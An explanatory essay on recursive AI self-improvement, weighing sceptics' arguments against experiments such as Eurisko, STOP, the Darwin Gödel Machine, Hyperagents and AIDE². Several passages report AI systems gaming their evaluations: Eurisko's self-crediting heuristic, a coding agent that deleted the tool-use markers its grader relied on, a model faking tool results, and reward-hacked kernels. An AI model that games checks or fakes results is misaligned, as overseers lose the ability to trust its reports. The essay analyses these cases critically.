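The best-known sceptics accept that programs can change themselves. Their doubts concern whether the gains can continue, and whether a system could keep finding and testing improvements with no outside help. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang set out one such case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a New Yorker essay of March 2021 that uses self-compiling compilers as an analogy. The compiler argument needs four premises:

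- A compiler that compiles itself is a real example of a program that improves itself.
- It improves only how efficiently it carries out what its source code already specifies.
- To produce better code than before, it would need new optimisation techniques, and programmers have to invent those.
- An AI that works on itself is in the same position. It can make its existing methods run faster, but it cannot come up with better ones.

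The first three are true, so the argument depends on the last. A compiler never writes new source code for itself, but a program that can write software might, and that code could include new optimisation techniques. Once a system can write, test and keep new techniques, it no longer has the limit that stopped the compiler. It may still stop finding useful techniques, but the compiler's example isn't evidence either way, because a compiler doesn't look for new ones.

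Chiang asked readers to imagine a person with an IQ of 300 trying to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply, suggests aiming for 301 and repeating the step 50 times. This makes each step easier to believe in, but the argument depends on the fiftieth step still being available after the first 49, which is the point in dispute.

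The blogger has a better answer to another of Chiang's doubts. Chiang doubted that intelligent systems have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how the system works. Computing power has turned out to be such a knob, since developers have used more of it to build more capable networks while understanding little of what the networks learned. This reply shows that a system can improve without understanding itself. It doesn't show that the system can keep improving without outside help, because a program that needs more chips for each improvement depends on whoever supplies them.

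Chiang also compared an AI with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, to a person locked in a room for a hundred years with a single assignment. The comparison is fair to one isolated program, but a laboratory would more likely run thousands of copies that divide up the work and test their ideas as they go.

### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind cannot become much more intelligent on its own. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

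Chollet first argued that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that any intelligence must be specialised for particular problems, as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

Yudkowsky answered with a coin whose bias is unknown. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

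(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. Another rule might always give heads a probability of 73 per cent. That rule is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others, while Laplace's rule adapts to any fixed bias and loses little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts each one, but Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. None of these methods would do well in a universe without patterns, and most of "all possible problems" are set in such universes. The actual world has patterns, so some methods are more general there than others.

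Chollet then argued that a mind can improve only together with its senses, body and surroundings. Improving the brain alone, he said, would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. Yudkowsky agreed that a system needs some experience of a problem, but pointed out that it might not need much. People took centuries to build up their knowledge of Go, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days.

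This reply is weaker than it looks, because Chollet could accept everything about AlphaGo Zero and still say that AI research isn't like Go. The entire environment of Go fits inside a computer, so gaining more experience takes only processing time. An AI testing a new training method may have to wait weeks for the result.

He also argued that human ability lies mostly in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and that individual brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He reasoned that since no person could build an AI greater than themselves alone, no AI could either. Yudkowsky replied by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If the processors were a thousand times faster instead, and the researchers thought at normal speed,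 he guessed at most a factor of 5. Yampolskiy calls the underlying question, whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one, the fundamental open problem of the field.

These are guesses, but they are useful because they come from a believer in the intelligence explosion, and even he expected bottlenecks to remove 95 per cent of the extra speed. At the remaining speed, a decade of research would still take only about ten weeks.

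Finally, Chollet claimed that recursive improvement is already common and doesn't explode. For example, better robots help to manufacture better robots, and money earns more money. He thought science was the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and that its progress had been roughly linear. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but argued that science accelerates because it uses its own results. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers to build computers. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies. He cited the growth of world GDP as a feedback process that has been exponential.

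Yudkowsky's GDP example shows that real feedback processes can grow exponentially. But his 2002 warning limits what either side can infer from history. If the brain is the improver, science and the economy are both weak self-improvement, because the brain stayed the same throughout. Their growth rates then set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast a system that can improve its own improver would grow. Chollet's bottlenecks are a good reason to expect such a system to be slower than a naive calculation suggests, but they don't make it impossible.

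### Bentley's demand

In October 2026, Live Science reported Bentley's demand that a self-improving system improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively. This is too strict as a definition, since better training can help on the same chips. But Bentley had given part of his reasoning for it eight years earlier, in a chapter of *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), the Spanish edition of a collection published by the European Parliament.

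The chapter's main premise is that intelligence develops only in response to difficulty. A system needs a steady supply of new, varied and increasingly complex challenges, and a reward for overcoming them. Bentley's example was the software police use to read number plates. Even if it could modify itself, it would never become more intelligent, because reading number plates doesn't require it to. He added that each kind of challenge needs a suitable structure, so more neurons or more computers won't help unless something organises them correctly. So a system that controls its own code but not its training has no source of new challenges. If it also can't test its changes in the world, it has no way to check whether it has met them.

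Bentley is right about the number-plate reader, but a system can sometimes produce its own challenges. AlphaGo Zero does this by playing against itself, and a model can write exercises to practise on. Bentley's argument is stronger outside games and mathematics, where a system often cannot tell whether it has solved a problem it set itself. The point about structure is less convincing now. In 2018 Bentley described AI as hundreds of types of highly specialised software, but by 2026 a single large model, trained in one general way, can write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems.

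Engineers have improved AI for decades without exhaustively testing any version, so a self-improving system doesn't need to either. Imperfect tests let some bad changes through, but progress continues if the good changes outweigh them. Someone deciding whether to trust a self-improving system might reasonably want Bentley's standard, but a system could fall well short of it and still improve.

### One program, a lineage or an organisation

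Whether a system counts as independent depends on where we draw its boundary. Chollet thought the recursive loop was already running at the level of civilisation. *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply to the New Yorker essay, quotes Chiang as also placing it "at the level of human civilization as a whole". Civilisation passes the independence test automatically because no one outside it could supply ideas, data or hardware, so we can't learn anything about AI from its passing. The same test is about as hard as it could be for a single program.

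Recursive self-improvement requires that whatever has improved also does the next round of improving, but the definition doesn't require a single program. Even AlphaGo Zero is better described as a series of networks, each of which produced the games that trained its replacement. Yampolskiy suggests that a recursive system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On this view, the "self" is a lineage in which each model builds the next and passes on its goals. The condition about goals is demanding, because a model that builds a more capable successor with different goals has advanced AI but has not improved itself by its own standards.

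An organisation is a still broader unit that includes the staff. Suppose a laboratory hires 500 researchers and its progress speeds up, then introduces a better model and its progress speeds up again. The organisation has improved itself both times, but the lineage of models contributed only to the second increase. The organisation is the more useful unit for predicting how fast AI will advance, because faster progress counts whether it comes from people or models. The lineage is the right unit for asking whether the process still needs people.

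## Programs that rewrite their own code

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, an early attempt at a program that could improve itself, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Yudkowsky wanted a version of it running in the background of his own project. The self-editing programs of the 2020s use language models instead of Eurisko's hand-written rules, but they share its basic design and one of its failures.

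### Eurisko

Lenat's previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It started from concepts in set theory and reached natural numbers, multiplication and primes, but then produced little of interest. Lenat blamed the heuristics. He had written them with sets in mind, and AM could not write new ones for numbers.

Eurisko's heuristics could operate on each other, or on themselves, because the program stored them in the same format as any other concept. Each heuristic was a record with separate slots for the conditions in which it applied, the actions it took and a number for its worth. For example, one heuristic looked for anything that was occasionally useful but usually a waste of time, and created narrower versions of it. It could narrow a mathematical operation or a heuristic that fired too often.

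Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game whose players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. The program simulated thousands of battles and kept the designs that won. Lenat entered the resulting fleets in the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. But he had regularly gone through Eurisko's output and thrown out the unpromising ideas, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40.

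One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that this was because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Eurisko was designed to change everything about itself, so its rules could edit any safeguard written in the same code. Lenat therefore put a small core of the program beyond their reach.

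Lenat and John Seely Brown discussed the limits of both programs in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematical notation, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. A heuristic written in Lisp is much longer, and a small change usually turns it into nonsense. Eurisko's slots helped because a rule often still made sense after one slot was altered. But this depended on having the right slots, and slots that suit one field may suit another poorly.

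Lenat later gave a broader explanation. He thought both programs had relied on the knowledge he put in at the start, and that they made less progress as they used it up. He concluded that a program needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand, and he worked on it for decades.

Eurisko was an attempt at strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms, because it changed the heuristics it used to improve itself. It is less clear whether the changed heuristics were better at finding further heuristics, because most of the evidence is Lenat's own account of runs he was steering.

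### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model supplies much of the general knowledge that Lenat found missing. It also removes the problem with Lisp, because a model trained on human code can make sensible changes to a long program. In October 2023 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues used this ability in the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a short program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code.

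Let *s* be a program and *u* a function that scores it. If *s* plans delivery routes, *u* might measure how short the routes are. An improver *I* takes both, calls the language model and returns a new program, *I*(*u*, *s*). To score the improver itself, we run it on a set of such tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*)) over the tasks (*u*, *s*).

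The recursive step relies on the fact that an improver is also a program and *û* is also a scoring function. The improver can therefore take its own source code as the program to improve:

*I*₁ = *I*₀(*û*, *I*₀), *I*₂ = *I*₁(*û*, *I*₁), and so on.

The seed improver, *I*₀, was deliberately simple. It asked the model for several better versions of a program and returned the one with the highest score. Later improvers used more elaborate methods. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) mentions genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions, and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck. The model was applying methods that computer scientists had known for decades to a new object.

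The outcome depended on the base model. With GPT-4, the average score on held-out tasks (tasks not used to choose the changes) rose over successive rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, which showed that a self-improvement loop can make the improver worse if the model's changes are bad enough. Both models are now old, so we can't infer from these results how a 2026 model would do.

STOP scores an improver by how well it improves other programs, so the gains with GPT-4 show that the improver got better at improving programs, at least on small algorithmic problems. The experiments ran for too few rounds to establish where the gains would have leveled off. The scoring function and the tasks were fixed, and so were the model's weights, which is why Zelikman and colleagues did not claim full recursive self-improvement.

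### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change will be beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the DGM, begins with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration produces a new agent:

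1. The DGM chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more on the SWE-bench benchmark. The strongest candidates there attempt a further 140.
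5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances an agent's score against how often the DGM has already used it. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children. Low-scoring agents therefore keep some chance of selection, which matters because a change may improve performance only after several more changes. The score fell at two steps in the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench.

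Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran three altered versions to find out which of its parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
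| No archive: each agent edits only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The DGM always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row, where the editor was fixed, is the most informative about self-improvement. The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points with the fixed editor, and letting the agents edit themselves added another 11, so most of the gain came from trying many edits and testing them. The fixed editor's gains tapered off early. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run of the full DGM would have brought further gains.

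The scores on the tasks that guided the search are somewhat inflated, as expected when a search picks the best of many agents on those tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search did not use, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, about the same as on the subset. The best agent scored 30.7 per cent, compared with 38 per cent on the subset, which is still more than double the starting score.

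The improvements were sensible engineering. The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view a range of lines and replace a particular passage. The descendants also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. These changes also worked with some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out after the model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent.

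On Polyglot, the changes hardly carried over to another model. The search had used o3-mini for the test tasks. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0 per cent and the best agent 33.3. Even the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the best agent with o3-mini after 80 iterations.

The DGM was also meant to get better at improving itself, and one measure suggests that it did. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the edits. But the figure was also 32.5 per cent for the version without an archive, even though its agents edited themselves. Self-editing seems to have helped only when the system could return to a good earlier agent after a bad edit.

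A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The runs with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each, so the comparisons matched the number of iterations but not the spending. Later systems cut this cost by choosing changes with less testing. Fu and colleagues, for instance, have a model compare agents before the slow tests finish, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by its descendants. The search in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) runs no task tests.

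Self-editing also helps agents that start from a much higher level. Ren and colleagues' comparison, published on 17 November 2026, used 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 60.0 per cent of them, and the DGM reached 86.7 per cent.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried the DGM on a different goal, giving it 150 iterations to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

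The scoring program detected the problem by looking for special markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The best genuine solution scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by deleting the code that added the markers. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

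Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the detection code from it. They found that such gaming was more common when the agent could read that code. Hiding the code evidently wasn't enough, because the test depended on a record that the agent controlled. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had exploited the same weakness. Lenat's solution, a protected core, would have worked here too if the core had included the logging.

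The DGM could not edit its archive, its rule for choosing parents, or the step in which o1 suggested an improvement. Its weights stayed fixed, although Zhang and colleagues hoped a later version might rewrite its own training script.

### Hyperagents

The suggestion step was a particular problem because people had written it for coding agents. The DGM also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself, which is plausible for coding but not for writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in a single program that can edit all of itself. One does the tasks, and the other proposes and makes the changes, including changes meant to improve how it does this.

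In coding, the editable version had no clear advantage over the DGM. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, similar to the DGM's rise from 14.2 to 30.7. It still matched an improvement procedure that people had designed for the purpose.

On other tasks, it did much better than the original DGM. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write a reward function, the formula that sets what a simulated four-legged robot learns to do. The table gives median results over five runs on held-out tasks.

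| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting score of zero in paper review is misleading because the agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The model could probably judge papers to some extent, and part of the rise in score came from fixing the format. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was also not statistically significant. They usefully replaced the work of adapting the system by hand, but did not clearly outperform the hand-adapted version.

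Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver separately. They took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The developed improvers had a median gain of 0.630, compared with zero for the original improver. Almost all of the benefit came from the improver, since transferring it without the task agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

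This is stronger evidence of carry-over than the DGM provided, because the improvers were working in a field they had not practised on. Two of their new habits are useful in any field, which helps to explain the carry-over. They had written code to track scores across generations, and they kept notes on what had worked. In one note, an improver recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept nearly everything, and planned a correction.

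However, the original improver was a weak baseline, as it usually failed even to get the answers into the right format. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 iterations, the advantage almost disappeared. Systems that began with a developed improver reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave a head start, but there is no sign that it raised the eventual level. Scores of this kind have a maximum, so some flattening is expected, and a test that left more room for improvement might have separated the two groups.

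The main experiments did not vary the model, the range of tasks, the testing method or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The September 2026 study of AI research agents

The programs described so far mostly practised on ordinary coding or on tasks unconnected with AI development. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on agents that do a type of AI research. Such an agent repeatedly edits a given piece of code to raise its score on a measure of performance. The researchers all work for Weco AI, which makes an agent of this kind, and they used its product both to run the experiment and as the human-developed baseline.

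AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks from three areas: training machine learning models, designing algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and improving the scaffolds of other AI systems. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The system accepts a rewrite only if the new agent's average grade is higher than the best so far.

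Two precautions make the grade more trustworthy. First, the research agent sees a public score while it works, but its grade comes from private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, so this separation kept out many false improvements. Second, each agent gets the same budget for each task, which has to cover both model calls and running its solutions, so it can't get a better grade just by spending more.

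#### Seven improvements in eight days

The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco program. It always built on its best solution so far and included the full history of its work in most of its requests to the model. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's product. In two further runs the loop accepted two and four rewrites, so repeated improvement was not limited to one run, though seven may have been more than usual.

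The first two improvements took six steps and the other five took 79, which looks like the usual diminishing returns, though seven improvements in one run are too few to measure a trend. Noise in the grades also obscures the pattern, because a lucky grade can put a worse agent in first place and raise the score that every later rewrite has to beat.

The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also sends the model a short summary of its work instead of the full history. By the end of a run, this made its requests 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which can allow more attempts on a fixed budget. Some of the gain therefore came from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting agent, whose requests sometimes grew too long for the model to accept.

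#### Held-out tasks and the human-developed agent

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites they kept. Three of the benchmarks were in familiar areas. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the search. The ranges are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
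|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Best after 47 steps | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Best after 85 steps | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's product | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, so the gains extended beyond the tasks used to select those agents. The weather result is especially good evidence of this. Both improved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and Weco's product each found something comparable at most once.

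The last two accepted rewrites added less. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved, while the MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 scores fell slightly. On most of these tasks, nearly all the progress came by the middle of the run.

Weco had developed its product over two years, and the final agent matched or beat it on all four benchmarks. However, on FML-Bench, where Srikanth and colleagues show that the product ranks above six other research agents, the final agent's lead is well within the margin of error. Its clearest win is on ALE-Bench, where the product did no better than the stripped-down starting agent. Matching two years of engineering in eight days is still impressive, even if the search had the advantage of starting from an existing design and using the product to make the rewrites.

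#### Less gaming, without selection for it

A search for high scores might produce agents that game them. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. They rewarded an agent for making a kernel run faster in isolation, then put the kernel into a real training program. They counted the result as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up.

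The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32 per cent for the final one (about 12), compared with 39 per cent for Weco's product. The measure can't distinguish deliberate tricks from unreliable kernels, so the drop may be due more to more reliable kernels than to fewer tricks. The outer loop added an instruction to the final agent's requests, reminding the model that private data would decide its score. This probably contributed to the drop, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

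The final agent also contained a change to the evaluation. One task's scoring program crashed if any test case failed, and a rewrite patched it so that the other cases could still count. This was a real repair, unlike the DGM agent's removal of the markers.

#### Whether the agent became a better improver

In the main run, Weco's product made every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the most recently accepted agent. In Yudkowsky's terms, however, it was weak self-improvement, because the agent being improved made none of the changes.

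Srikanth and colleagues tested strong self-improvement separately, in what they called an ignition test. The best agent after 47 steps controlled the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps each, and Weco's product controlled it in another three. All six runs started from the same agent. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the product. The improved agent's runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the product, but three runs each are too few to show that this difference is real. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

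The improved agent could at least rewrite agents, which was not guaranteed, since the search had selected it for research tasks. The test did not include runs with the starting agent in charge, so we can't tell from it whether the rewrites made the agent better at improving agents than it was originally. Comparing the improved agent with Weco's product doesn't answer that question.

The positive result from Hyperagents is easy to reconcile with the inconclusive one here, because the hyperagents' improvers had to beat a crude original that nearly always failed, while Weco's agent had to beat the result of two years' work. Self-editing may quickly make a poor improver competent, then add much less as long as the model stays the same.

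How much a scaffold can add also depends on the model and the task. On ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 on a larger budget with Gemini 3 Flash, the inexpensive model used in the search. The starting agent scored 1796 with Anthropic's far more expensive Fable 5, so the better code more than made up for the difference between the models. On MLE-Bench, though, the improved scaffold made no clear difference with Fable 5, which suggests that a strong model already does some of what the scaffold was meant to do. A system would probably have to change the model itself to improve further on such tasks.

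## AI systems that help to train their successors

Changing the model itself is harder than editing a scaffold, because every test requires a training run. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search that rewrites the scaffold of a small model. Measuring an edit there took 192 task attempts, four at each of 48 tasks, and no training.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training experiment on a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) costs roughly a thousand times as much as one on a model with 124 million. The larger experiment takes hours or days to produce a result instead of minutes.

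Noise makes this worse. Two runs of the same training procedure rarely give the same score, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. Suppose that chance typically moves a score by 0.01, and that a new procedure adds 0.01. A researcher then needs eight runs of each procedure, old and new, for the gain to equal two standard errors. At five minutes each, these 16 runs take 80 minutes on one processor. If each run occupies a whole cluster for a day, they take 16 days.

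An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the risk of relying on cheaper trials with small models. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, but their result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

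### A-Evolve-Training

Shi and colleagues at Amazon had agents run the experiments directly on a larger model. They entered a competition in which everyone post-trains the same 30-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule to work out, such as one that transforms a string of bits.

In each round, eight identical coding agents each received a copy of a training setup that people had prepared and checked. One ran it as a baseline to measure noise. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. They edited the code and data, launched training jobs, fixed crashes and recorded the scores. Another agent, the meta agent, then read a summary of all eight results and rewrote the search policy, a document with instructions for the next round's agents on which settings to start from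 and what to try.

The agents could not change the evaluation, the original setup or the meta agent's standing instructions. The setup stayed the same even when a new recipe beat it, so that results from different rounds remained comparable. Lessons reached the next round only through the policy. An earlier design more closely resembled a human research team, with specialised agents for data, training and evaluation that passed unfinished work to one another. It failed, and Shi and colleagues blame unnoticed differences that built up with each handover.

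The campaign ran for four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention after the setup was ready.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | The setup that people wrote |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better schedules and other basic settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining the first gains and checking them for noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Concentrating on the weakest type of puzzle |
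| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the puzzle types and choosing between saved versions of the model by a different criterion |

The final model ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. It completed the process on both, but they had no human results for comparison.

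In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, where the model had looked weakest. The leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that equations were not holding the model back. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal score.

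Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about the search itself, beyond ordinary optimisation. The change of policy was sensible, and a less careful system might have kept optimising the internal score. But people had already written into the meta agent's standing instructions that the leaderboard was authoritative and that it should watch the gap between the two scores, so the agent applied this principle well but didn't have to discover it.

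It is also hard to show that the later choices were better. The leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the new policy did not speed up progress, although it may have kept it from stopping. Nobody ran a fourth round under the old policy for comparison, and the result comes from a single campaign. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the system used it after every round to guide its next choices, so some of the gain may be specific to that test. Human entrants could see the public leaderboard too, so the ranking is more informative than the score.

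The trained model never took over any of the research. It got better at puzzles, while the agents that trained it changed only in the policy they followed. The system changed weights, which are more important than a scaffold, but they were the weights of a different model.

### Making training faster

It is much easier to test whether a change makes training faster than whether it makes the resulting model better. An engineer can time a piece of training code and check its output within minutes, without waiting for a model to finish training. AI systems have had some of their earliest practical successes in speeding up training code.

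Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known early case. AlphaEvolve stores a population of programs and prompts Gemini models to write new variants of them. Automatic tests score each variant, and the better programs serve as examples in later prompts. Google used it on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The processor has to split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best split depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve found a splitting rule that made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Finding the rule took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' work.

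AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model had helped to train its own successors. As with the self-compiling compiler, the immediate effect is that the same work finishes slightly sooner. But the speed-up is in production, on one of the largest computing jobs in the industry. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Meta has a comparable system for writing kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that it made one set of production workloads run 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development time from weeks to hours.

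Anthropic's reported gains look much larger. With each model release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

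The comparison between models is informative because the task stayed the same. The multiple is not a forecast for real training, as Anthropic points out, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the first announcement, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had presumably left much less waste for AlphaEvolve to find in Gemini's training code.

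#### Why a large speed-up can have a small effect

Even a real 52-fold speed-up might make little difference if it applied to only one part of the process. Suppose a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If one part of a process takes 20 per cent of the time and becomes 52 times faster, the new total time is 0.80 + 0.20/52, or about 0.804, of the old one. The whole process is then only about 1.24 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

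| Share of total time | Part becomes 3 times faster | Part becomes 52 times faster | Part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If a part of the work takes 20 per cent of the total time, increasing the speed-up of that part from 3 times to 52 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.15 to 1.24 times. Further progress on that part would add almost nothing, since even completing it instantly would give an overall speed-up of 1.25 times.

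The same reasoning explains AlphaEvolve's two figures. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saved 1 per cent of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it, so no improvement to the kernel could have saved more than about 5 per cent.

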